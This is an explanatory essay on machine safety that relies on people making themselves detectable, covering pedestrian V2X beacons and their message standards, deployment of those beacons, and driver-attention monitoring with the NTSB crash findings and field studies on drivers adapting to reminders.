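# When AI Safety Depends on People Being Visible to Machines

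## What it means for a machine's safety to depend on a visible person

Some automated systems are safe only if the people around them make themselves known. A pedestrian may have to carry a radio transmitter, a driver may have to sit in view of a camera, and the user of a powerful AI model may have to show a passport. Specialists mostly discuss these arrangements separately, as matters of road safety, aviation, employment or internet policy. In each, the designer has given the person some of the machine's safety work. The person must supply a signal, meaning anything someone must carry, present or emit so that a machine can act safely towards them.

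Suppose one car brakes for anyone its cameras detect, whether or not that person owns a phone or knows the car is coming. A second car has weaker cameras, which its maker has defended to the regulator on the grounds that pedestrians in the area carry transmitters that report their position. The two cars may be equally safe on a street where everyone carries a transmitter. But if a child runs out without one, the first car can still detect her as it would anyone else, while the second has only its weaker cameras. The first car uses non-cooperative detection, which needs nothing from the person detected. The second relies on cooperative detection, which works only if the person sends a signal.

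### How "people will signal" enters a safety case

The standard way for a maker to argue to the regulator that a system is safe is a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular operating environment. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, lists its parts: a claim of safety, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, evidence for each of these, and the context in which all of it holds.

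Regulators increasingly ask for such a document. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the legal texts, a draft regulation under the UN's 1958 vehicle treaty, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July, and a six-month period must pass before it counts as adopted. In the United States, UL Standards & Engagement, a standards body, describes a bill that would require a safety case for driverless trucks.

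For the transmitter car, the top claim of the argument might be that the car does not hit pedestrians. The maker splits this into one claim for pedestrians in plain view and one for those hidden, for example behind a parked van. The claim for hidden pedestrians is that the car receives a radio message in time to brake, and the evidence is a set of track tests in which 99% of messages arrived in time. The context is that pedestrians carry a working transmitter and have switched it on. The track tests provide no evidence of this, because the testers handed out the transmitters themselves.

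A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *c* be the share of pedestrians who carry a working transmitter and *r* the share of messages that arrive in time. The car then misses a fraction 1 − *cr* of hidden pedestrians. With *r* at 0.99 and everyone equipped, it misses 1 in 100. If only 60 percent are equipped, it misses about 41 in 100, and every test report in the file is still accurate. (The figures are invented; only the relation between them matters.)

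A safety case can include this kind of reliance. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, asks for an argument that covers infrastructure and processes as well as the vehicle. The argument can therefore legitimately rely on equipment outside the car. The maker must then say who or what copes when conditions depart from the stated environment, a question Koopman asks about all autonomous systems. Here, those departures include a pedestrian whose device has a flat battery.

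Every automated car needs some assumptions about people, because without them it could never drive past a pavement in case someone leapt into the road. Under the engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022, designers set these assumptions as limits on the speed, acceleration and heading they can reasonably expect of other road users, including people who cross where there is no crosswalk. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, worked out such limits from almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen. In 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car, the highest sideways speed was about 0.22 metres per second, and nobody drifted more than about 0.55 metres from their line. They had only three cases of a pedestrian walking in the road ahead of a car, and they warn that the resulting limit may not be representative.

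These limits come from watching what people already do, whereas the assumption that pedestrians carry transmitters describes what people would have to start doing. Under the standard's definition, quoted by Certad and colleagues, behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers movement, not equipment, but if the same test were applied to equipment, the assumption would fare badly because pedestrians without transmitters are highly foreseeable.

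The comparison with a competent human driver supports the same conclusion, up to a limit. Human drivers receive no radio messages from pedestrians, so a car falls short of the human standard if it needs a beacon (a device or phone that broadcasts its holder's position) to find someone an ordinary driver would have seen. If no driver could have seen the person, a beacon adds protection beyond that standard. A beacon can therefore supplement a car that is safe without it or be necessary for the car to be safe at all, and much of the dispute over signals is about which role it plays in a given design.

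### What a signal discloses, and how the machine gets it

Signals differ in how much they reveal about a person. Some reveal only that someone is present, which is enough for a car to brake. Others reveal a category, such as whether the person is human or an adult. A website closed to children needs only one fact about a visitor's age. Other signals reveal which named person it is, and a company that wants to keep out a customer it has already banned needs something close to that.

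They also differ in how the machine obtains them. People may carry a beacon that transmits whether or not anyone has asked. They may authenticate on request by answering a challenge at a particular moment, such as log-in. Or the machine may sense them continuously while it operates near them or for them. Together, the two distinctions give nine combinations.

| What the machine learns | Carried beacon | Authentication on request | Continuous sensing |
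|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence** | A cyclist's phone or a light aircraft broadcasts its position | A train driver presses a button to show that someone is at the controls | A car's cameras or a factory robot's scanner find a person in the way |
| **Category** | A tag marks its wearer as a road worker | A user proves that they are over 18, or that they are a real person | A cabin camera classes a driver as attentive or drowsy |
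| **Identity** | A badge transmits an employee's number | An AI company compares a user's passport with a live photograph | An employer or AI company logs what a named person does |

Presence signals, identity signals and continuous sensing can overlap. Pilots use the term electronic conspicuity when an aircraft broadcasts its position so that others can avoid it. The broadcast usually includes a code for that particular aircraft, so it signals identity as well as presence. Continuous sensing can also require cooperation, even though a camera doesn't need the person to carry a transmitter. If a vehicle will not run when its camera cannot read the driver's face, the driver has to take off sunglasses and stay in frame.

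### Legibility and enveloping

Two older ideas help describe what these designs require of people. The first is legibility, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott set out to explain why states had always treated nomads, runaway serfs and other people who move around as a nuisance. He found that the premodern state was "partially blind" and knew little about its subjects' wealth, land, whereabouts or even identity. Officials made society more legible by imposing permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers, which replaced complicated local customs with something a stranger could read. Applied to machines, legibility means how easily an outside system can detect, classify or identify a person.

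In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott gives an everyday example of why visibility can matter for safety. People in Guilford, Connecticut, call the road to Durham the Durham Road, and so do people in several other towns with a road to Durham. The name works for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher can't tell from it which road a bleeding caller is beside, so the state map calls Guilford's road Route 77. A car's software, like the dispatcher, has no local knowledge, and the argument for beacons is essentially the same as the argument for the name Route 77. In a reply in the same issue, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people it cannot see.

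The same essay gives an example of the harm. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street to estimate a house's size. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. People change how they live to suit whatever the observer measures, including people who gain nothing by it.

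Scott calls these simplifications "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", as necessary to welfare and freedom as to a despot, so he is not against legibility itself. In his account, they lead to catastrophe only when combined with a grandiose faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He also extends the argument to large companies, which simplify just as much as governments but need the simplification to be profitable. This applies here because companies build most of the machines in question.

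In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean adapting surroundings to what machines can handle. His stock example is the dishwasher, for which engineers built a waterproof box where a very simple machine could do the job, rather than a robot to stand at the sink. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), he adds that more capable machines need less enveloping, and forecasts that driverless cars will become commonplace once we have enveloped the environment around them. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he compares two ways of getting a car to obey road signs. One is a vision system that reads any sign in any weather, which he thinks is logically possible but unlikely in practice. The other is to refit all the signs in a bounded place,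 such as an airport, so that they send radio signals to the car.

That forecast has proved only partly right. Driverless cars now cross ordinary intersections in San Francisco, such as one pictured by UN News, among pedestrians who carry nothing to help the cars. Waymo, which runs the cars, maps its streets in advance, so some enveloping remains, but only of the streets.

If a pedestrian replaces the road sign, Floridi's example becomes the transmitter car. Unlike a sign, a person may forget to charge a battery or want to keep their location private. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) already counted people online, along with sensors and radio tags, as part of the trend. In his 2011 essay, he had warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them" because they would not work otherwise. Enveloping is the process that makes a person legible to a machine that cannot manage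 without it.

### Two ways to be wrong about a person

A system that looks for people can make two kinds of error. It can miss someone it needs to notice, such as a pedestrian behind a van, a driver who has dozed off, a child on an adult service, or a single operator behind a thousand accounts. It can also wrongly flag or refuse someone, as when a car brakes hard for a phone left on a wall, a camera reports an alert driver as drowsy, or an age check turns away a woman of thirty. For a given detector, a more sensitive setting reduces misses but produces more wrongful flags. Reducing both requires a better detector or more information from the person.

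Misses and false alarms harm different people. On the road, a miss can injure or kill the pedestrian, while a needless stop jolts the passengers and startles the driver behind, or at worst causes a collision. A designer will therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. When a system checks its users and misses someone who means harm, the victims are usually third parties who never used the service. If it wrongly refuses someone, only that person is harmed, and they often have nobody to appeal to.

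When serious misuse is rare, a check wrongly flags more people than one might expect. Suppose one user in 10,000 intends serious misuse, and a check catches 99 percent of these users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it catches 99 of the 100 misusers and flags 9,999 innocent people, about a hundred for each misuser caught.

Dependence on a signal also changes who the machine fails to detect. Cameras miss people in the dark, in the rain or behind obstacles, which includes everyone at some point, while a system that relies on beacons repeatedly misses the same people, those without one. If the safety case lists carrying a beacon as a condition, the manufacturer can describe these people as outside its conditions, and the car's failure to detect a pedestrian starts to look like the pedestrian's failure to carry a beacon.

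### Six positions

People who have thought about these designs fall into six groups. Advocates of beacons want pedestrians and cyclists to broadcast their position, because cameras can't detect someone behind a parked van. Advocates of monitoring think anyone who shares control of a machine, or a workplace with one, should accept being observed for as long as it runs. A third group wants the providers of powerful AI to know which named person is using it. Supporters of personhood credentials think it is enough for people to prove that they are real and hold only one account, without revealing who they are. A fifth group opposes all four positions, holding that a machine must protect people who send no signal and should stay out of places where it can't. The last group would instead require AI agents to disclose what they are and who is behind them.

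They disagree about how much safety a signal adds, given what the machine can do without it and how easily a determined person can evade or fake it. They also disagree about whether a signal sent for safety can be kept to that purpose or will eventually become a record of where people went and what they did. Finally, they disagree about whether the exclusion of people who have no phone, no papers or no face that the camera can read is a fault that better design will fix or a reason not to base the system on signals.

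## The case for beacons on pedestrians and cyclists

Advocates of beacons point out that cameras miss people in the dark or behind a parked van, and that better software can't fix this. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, works in the dark, but the van blocks it too. Radio signals work equally well at night and can get past the van, partly by bouncing off surrounding objects. A car can therefore receive a signal from a pedestrian's beacon before its sensors can detect her.

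Engineers call this kind of messaging V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything", because it can link a car to other cars, roadside equipment and people. Kenney (2026) writes in *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication* that V2X supplements a car's own sensors with detection past obstacles, longer range, higher accuracy and advance notice of what someone intends to do. Kenney directs research at Toyota InfoTech Labs and has worked on V2X since 2007.

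The people beacons would protect have gained least from safer cars. *Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2020), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, reports that annual road deaths in the EU fell from 54,000 in 2001 to 25,100 in 2018. Vehicle safety features brought the largest improvements, while the smallest were among vulnerable road users, meaning people with no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists. *Towards Cooperative VRUs* (Martín-Pérez, Amador and colleagues, 2023) puts pedestrian deaths in traffic worldwide at more than 270,000 a year. Beacons also look cheap, since many pedestrians and cyclists already carry a smartphone.

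Supporters use a US government estimate, cited by Kenney, that V2X addresses 80 percent of crash scenarios. The estimate is a poor guide to what a pedestrian would gain, because all but one of the applications listed beside it are for preventing collisions between vehicles, and the exception is a red-light warning.

### One message, from phone to brake

In the United States, a pedestrian's device would send a Personal Safety Message (PSM). Its format comes from a message dictionary called J2735, whose September 2024 edition is SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024). A companion document, J2945/9, recommends how devices should perform. European devices would send a VRU Awareness Message (VAM), where VRU stands for vulnerable road user. The standard for it is TS 103 300, and the part that specifies the message is ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vulnerable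 Road Users (VRU) awareness* (2023), from Europe's telecoms standards body. With a phone as the sender, the European version works roughly like this:

1. The phone works out whether its owner is currently a vulnerable road user, because someone on a bus has no need to transmit. 5GAA expects motion sensors and software to do this, since people can't be relied on to update their status by hand.
2. The phone fixes its position by satellite and estimates the error, as an ellipse that should contain the true position 95 percent of the time.
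3. At least ten times a second, it checks whether enough has changed to justify a message. If so, it has 50 milliseconds to assemble one.
4. It signs the message with a private key. A certificate lets the car confirm that the sender is authorised and that nobody has altered the contents. (Devices change certificates to make tracking harder.)
5. It broadcasts the message to every receiver in range and doesn't wait for a reply.
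6. The car compares the pedestrian's position and movement with its own, estimates the risk of a collision, and warns the driver or brakes.

The standards specify the sender's behaviour, but Kenney explains that they typically leave the receiver's behaviour open, so the same message might make one car brake, display an icon on another's dashboard and have no effect on a third.

The two messages have much the same contents. The American column follows the fields checked in a test plan for the US Department of Transportation (Yoseph, Balse and colleagues, 2020, *Infrastructure Connectivity Certification Test Procedures for Infrastructure-Based Connected Automated Vehicle Components*).

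| | European message (VAM) | American message (PSM) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | Changeable station number; pedestrian, cyclist or animal | Sender ID; type of user |
| **Time and place** | Time, position, error ellipse | Time, position, accuracy |
| **Movement** | Heading, speed, acceleration; optionally turn rate and lane, including pavements and cycle paths | Heading, speed, acceleration |
| **Path** | Optionally, up to 40 past points and 15 predicted ones, reaching at most 10 seconds ahead | Past points |
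| **Description** | Every two seconds: subtype, such as road worker or wheelchair user, and size class | Not among the fields tested |

The European message format sorts pedestrians into size classes, with a boundary at 1.5 metres because a parked car hides anyone shorter. A bicycle can report that its rider has stopped pedalling or is braking hard. A phone can report that its owner is typing, calling or playing a game, although ETSI has it send "unavailable" unless the owner has agreed to share this.

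A phone must wait at least 100 milliseconds between VAMs and normally sends one at least every five seconds. It sends one sooner if its owner has moved more than 4 metres since the last message, or has changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second or direction by more than 4 degrees. It also sends one if the estimated probability of crossing paths with another road user changes by more than 10 percent, a vehicle comes within a minimum safe distance, or the owner joins a cluster of pedestrians for whom one device transmits. To save radio capacity, a phone can skip messages if a phone beside it has just sent nearly the same information. For V2X on phones generally, *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2020) gives the same limit of ten messages a second, each carrying 50 to 300 bytes before the security data.

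Someone walking steadily sends far fewer than ten messages a second. Martín-Pérez and colleagues show that movement alone produces ω / ⌈ωΔ/σ⌉ messages a second, where ω is the number of position checks per second, Δ is the distance threshold, σ is the walking speed, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With ten checks a second, a 4-metre threshold and an average walking speed of 1.34 metres per second, this comes to 10/30, or one message every three seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres.

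The direction trigger partly fills this gap. Someone who turns off the pavement to cross the road changes direction by far more than 4 degrees, so their phone sends a message at the next check. The safe-distance trigger would come too late to help much, because under ETSI's formula the safe distance for an average walker is about 7 metres, which the car covers in half a second.

### Direct radio, the mobile network and the roadside

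The simplest method is to send a signal directly from the pedestrian's device to the car, in a band around 5.9 GHz that most regions reserve for road safety. This needs no base station or subscription, and the delay is very short. There are two competing families of radio technology for this, one derived from Wi-Fi and one from mobile phone standards, and they can't communicate with each other.

Ordinary phones are the obstacle. Genovese, Rapelli and colleagues (2024) reported in *ETSI-Compliant Protection of Connected Vulnerable Road Users* that no existing smartphone supported the dedicated frequencies. For their field trial in Turin, they needed a circuit board, a satellite receiver, two antennas and a 12-volt power supply. This was too much for a pedestrian to carry comfortably, so they put most of it in the bag under a child's stroller.

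A phone can instead send its position through the mobile network it already uses. Amador Molina, Ronelöv and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of Vulnerable Road Users using Hybrid Vehicular Networks*, built such a system with AstaZero, a vehicle test ground in Sweden. An app sent the phone's position to a server, and other software passed it from there to a roadside unit. The unit broadcast the position as a PSM, and a receiver in the car displayed an icon on a tablet in front of the driver. On a Gothenburg street, the unit's signal reached the car from about 130 metres away. On the test track, the icon for a pedestrian walking behind a truck appeared before the driver could see the pedestrian.

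This route works with phones that people already own, but it has more parts that can fail. The phones' operating systems supplied up-to-date positions only while the app was open on an unlocked screen, so a phone in a pocket gave no reliable protection. The server was a single point of failure. Some designs, including two described in *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024), process data close to the base station to reduce the delay. Neither of those two addressed what happens when large numbers of pedestrians and cars use the system at once.

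Neither route works for a child who has no phone. 5GAA describes a scenario in which something blocks a driver's view of such a child at a crossing, and proposes a roadside unit that detects her with cameras, lidar or radar and alerts approaching cars. Kenney calls this acting as a "proxy" for the pedestrian and notes that Japan already does it. NHTSA (2024), the US road safety agency, describes research on roadside detectors that broadcast on behalf of people without a device. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), a technical report on phones as road-safety devices, also includes roadside units that detect people who carry no device.

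With a roadside proxy, the car still depends on a radio message, but the city is responsible for sending it and the pedestrian needs to do nothing. This weakens the case for personal beacons wherever a city has installed proxies. 5GAA wants proxies at as many crossings as possible, and argues that protection everywhere else has to rely on what people and vehicles carry. The best argument for a beacon is the case of a child who steps out between parked cars halfway down a side street, far from any roadside unit.

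### A child steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling along that street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and the driver first sees the child from 15 metres away. Every extra half-second of warning would add 6.9 metres to that distance.

The benefit depends on the stopping distance. For a car at 64 km/h, Amador Molina and colleagues cite a typical driver reaction time of 0.66 seconds and a braking time of 2.52 seconds, which implies a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared. With the same reaction time and deceleration, a car at 50 km/h travels 9.2 metres before the driver brakes and 13.8 metres while braking, about 23 metres in all. If *v* is the car's speed, *a* its deceleration, *r* the reaction time, *d* the 15 metres and *t* the extra warning, the square of the impact speed is *v*² − 2*a*(*d* + *vt* − *vr*), and the car stops in time if this is zero or less.

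| Extra warning | Distance gained | Distance to the child at the warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 15.0 m | Hits her at 38 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 21.9 m | Hits her at 13 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 28.9 m | Stops 6 m short |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 35.8 m | Stops 13 m short |
| 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 42.8 m | Stops 20 m short |

A warning half a second earlier cuts the impact speed by 25 km/h, and a warning one second earlier prevents the collision. This is the strongest case for the beacon, and it assumes that the child has a working device, that the car has a receiver and that the driver reacts to an alert as fast as to the sight of a child. An automated car could brake sooner, which would further improve the outcomes with an early warning.

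The extra time depends on how long the child takes to cross behind the van. If the van is 2 metres wide, a child at average walking speed takes 1.5 seconds, and one running at 3 metres per second takes about 0.7. Checking for a change and assembling the message can take 0.15 seconds of that. A car that responds only once the child has left the pavement therefore gains about 1.3 seconds if she is walking, which is plenty, and about half a second if she is running.

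Any longer warning requires a prediction. 5GAA proposes a target of 4 seconds and considers less than 2 seconds less useful. Four seconds before the collision, the walking child is still on the pavement, more than 5 metres from the point of impact. Most children on the pavement stay there, so the car would have to predict that this child will step into the road. 5GAA itself described pedestrian path prediction as immature, and it wanted positions accurate to 0.1 metres to tell the kerb from the road.

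### Where deployment stands in 2026

Millions of cars already have V2X radios, though they are very unevenly spread. Kenney gave these figures in May 2026:

| Region | Vehicles with V2X | Type of radio | Reserved spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | More than 2.5 million, since 2019 | Wi-Fi family | 70 MHz |
| Japan | More than 700,000, since 2015 | Wi-Fi family, in a separate 760 MHz band | 10 MHz, with 30 MHz more to come at 5.9 GHz |
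| China | About 100,000 active | Mobile family | 20 MHz |
| United States | Very few | Mobile family | 30 MHz |

Volkswagen's ID.4 is among the European models. But these counts cover cars that can exchange messages with other cars, and they don't show how many would respond to a pedestrian. ETSI recommends but does not require that vehicles be able to receive VAMs.

The American figure is low partly because the rules kept changing. In 2014 the US government began work on requiring new cars to carry Wi-Fi-type V2X radios. J2945/9, published as SAE International's *Vulnerable Road User Safety Message Minimum Performance Requirements* (2017), assumed this rule was coming, but the plan ended the same year. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the band's 75 MHz to ordinary Wi-Fi. In 2024 it completed the switch to the mobile family, which made the earlier equipment obsolete.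 Toyota had announced a launch for 2021 but paused it in 2019, citing uncertainty about the rules.

US policy now concentrates on the roadside. In August 2024, the Department of Transportation published a plan to equip 20 percent of intersections by 2028 and 75 percent by 2036. Its goals for carmakers are more modest, with two taking part by 2028 and six by 2036. In March 2026, 31 states had at least some direct V2X equipment, and Kenney expected the department to update the plan.

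V2X barely includes pedestrians so far. Kenney still described phones that can use the V2X band as a way a pedestrian "might participate". Bicycles and scooters are closer to being included because they have room for a separate unit and a larger battery. Suppliers are working on cheap devices for them, and the Coalition for Cyclist Safety is pressing for V2X now. ITE (2023), an association of transport engineers, listed bicycle units among the gaps ready for standardisation.

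Standards bodies are still preparing for products that few people can buy. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Conformance test specifications for Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) sets out how to test whether a device follows the VAM rules. ITU's *Requirements for vulnerable road users protection services using vehicle gateway* (2025) has a chapter on what a pedestrian's device must do.

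Kenney attributes the slow progress to commercial incentives. A carmaker knows what a V2X radio costs, but its benefit to the buyer depends on how many other people have one, so there is little advantage in going first. The industry used to assume that cars would get radios first and that pedestrians and cyclists would follow once enough cars could receive their signals. Kenney now thinks the boom in scooters and e-bikes, and the injuries that have come with it, could lead their riders to get radios earlier.

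### Supplement or requirement

Proponents seem to regard the beacon as a supplement to a car's own sensors. Kenney describes V2X as "a complement to sensor-based safety", and ETSI expects cars to use pedestrians' messages "to enhance their overall perception". Kenney, ETSI and 5GAA do not propose requiring pedestrians to carry a beacon. ETSI treats sending messages as a personal decision to trade some privacy for some safety, and the abandoned American rule would have applied only to vehicles.

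Kenney goes further in the same sentence, calling V2X "a necessary tool" for reaching zero road deaths. If that is right, sensors alone will always leave some people unprotected, and a government serious about reaching zero will need either a beacon on almost everyone or a detector almost everywhere. 5GAA also goes further, describing an app that lets a pedestrian ask an approaching vehicle for permission to cross and wait for the answer on the screen. It expected this kind of service to reach the market quickly but judged collision warnings based on pedestrians' own messages "not yet ready".

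ETSI's standard also makes it the vulnerable road user's responsibility "to detect the false negative situation or danger and avoid accidents" when the system fails to give a warning. This can be read as sensible advice to keep looking both ways, which is consistent with treating the system as a supplement, but the passage gives the driver no comparable duty.

Beacons are easier to require on private ground. After their trial, Amador Molina and colleagues decided not to depend on visitors' phones, because a visitor could withdraw the app's permission to use their location, even by accident. They planned to use small computers instead, most likely attached to the safety vests that AstaZero hands out before anyone enters. The operator of a test ground controls the gate and can check that everyone inside is wearing one, which no city can do for its streets.

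## The case for continuous monitoring of drivers and workers

Employers have the same power over a factory or mine as an operator has over a test ground. Carmakers have a weaker version, since a car can switch off a feature when the driver stops cooperating. Advocates of continuous monitoring want to use this power wherever a machine shares control or space with a person. They argue that the machine must monitor the person's state continuously, because a check at the start of a trip or shift can be out of date within seconds.

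The case is clearest for partially automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. The safety case for such a car depends on the driver watching, and a driving licence can't establish that, because a licensed driver may be reading a text message. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites decades of research from several industries showing that people are bad at supervising automation. The car relies on the driver being alert but takes away the work that kept them alert, so advocates conclude that it has to keep checking that the driver is paying attention.

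### From the driver's eyes to the brakes

A typical monitoring system has a small camera on the steering column or dashboard, with infrared light so it works at night. Software finds the driver's face, estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen. A timer measures how long the gaze stays off the road. To detect drowsiness, the software usually tracks how often and how long the eyelids close, though some cars monitor steering for erratic movements instead.

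Readiness to take over is harder to measure. Cars infer it from the driver's gaze and head position, or from sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In the 2022 cars that the NTSB examined, the warnings escalated like this:

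1. After the driver had looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the car displayed a warning on the instrument panel. It also sounded a chime, unless the driver was already looking at the panel.
2. A driver who kept looking at the panel heard the chime 3 seconds later.
3. If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and a warning the driver could feel.
4. Finally, the car braked to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it couldn't detect the lane lines.

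A single look at the road, even for 0.2 seconds, reset the timer. The camera did not check for drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature for that, but it relied on variations in steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering.

### What Europe requires and the United States does not

The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 7 July 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590*, 2023). The requirement was extended to all new cars, lorries and buses on 7 July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nya EU-krav gör förarövervakning obligatorisk i alla nya fordon* (2026). A proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU rule came before a UN forum in March 2026 (UNECE, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

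The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the technical requirements. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 49 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds to either limit in difficult conditions. "Down" means roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level, and by default it excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them.

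The rule requires a warning but not braking. Depending on the car, drivers can switch off the warnings or the whole system, though it comes back on the next time the car starts. Some drivers may well switch it off, since testers in Germany found the beeping annoying, according to n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent requirement. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, is still doing research and presented early results in November 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, urged NHTSA to require effective monitoring in every new car with partial automation. NHTSA has also missed Congress's deadline for a rule on technology to stop drunk driving. The planned rule has prompted social media posts about surveillance cameras and remote shutdowns, which Consumer Reports rebutted in *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch'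 in 2027*.

Safety ratings put more pressure on carmakers than the law does. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, gives its top rating only to cars with eye-tracking, and its limits are stricter than those in EU law.

| | Ford BlueCruise, 2022 cars | EU legal minimum | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One long look away** | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, 6 s from 20 km/h | Warning after 3 s |
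| **Repeated short looks away** | Not counted | No separate limit | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| **Look at the road that resets the timer** | 0.2 s | Carmaker decides, with a minimum of 0.05 s | 2 s |
| **Phone held at the top of the wheel** | Missed in the NTSB's test | Outside the area covered by default | Must detect phones in set positions on the wheel |

### Whether monitoring keeps eyes on the road

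Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how drivers can pass camera monitoring without paying attention. In one, on a Texas highway, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, glancing at the road for 0.4 seconds or less in between. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the system classified him as attentive.

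The car had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Both times he looked up and then went back to the screen. The NTSB calculated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit. A system that met only the EU minimum might not have warned him again in the final five seconds, because none of those glances away from the road lasted 3.5 seconds.

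Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The camera recorded her as facing the windscreen, but the one photograph it saved showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position with another driver, the system consistently classed looking at the phone as looking at the road. Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and promised to consider the recommendations seriously, David Shepardson reported for Reuters.

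Investigators chose these cases because people had died, so the cases can't show how many crashes monitoring prevents. For ordinary driving, the best evidence comes from two field studies by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The cars in both studies checked for hands on the wheel by sensing small steering movements, and neither car used a camera to decide when to warn the driver.

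Mueller and colleagues lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and recorded them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. If a driver ignored the reminders, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
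| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned the system's timing. They responded to reminders sooner, which avoided the serious penalties, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Some drivers silenced a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee. The sensors also failed to detect hands that were on the wheel. In 52 percent of the first-stage cases where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one was already touching the wheel.

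Mueller and colleagues reach the fairly hopeful conclusion that if drivers adapt to whatever limits the car sets, stricter limits should produce safer driving. The fall in lockouts gives this some support, although one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The other study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 drivers for four weeks in Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist. Drivers were more likely to use their phones, eat, or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, at least in the last two weeks. Two of the three groups got worse over time. The third was distracted from the start, for more than 30 percent of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports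 that in an earlier Volvo study, drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as in manual driving.

Volvo had made the warnings in the third group's cars the most insistent by adding red icons and pulsing tones. The researchers had also changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits, so the group's results don't show that the stronger warnings failed.

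Neither study included drivers who had automation without reminders, so they can't show how much worse attention would have been without monitoring. They do show that reminders based on steering failed to keep drivers as attentive as they were when driving manually. Cameras measure attention more directly, but the Texas driver got around one by responding to each warning and then looking away again. A system that counts repeated glances away from the road would catch this, but it would still miss someone who stares at the road while thinking about something else.

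### How far a robot must stay from a person

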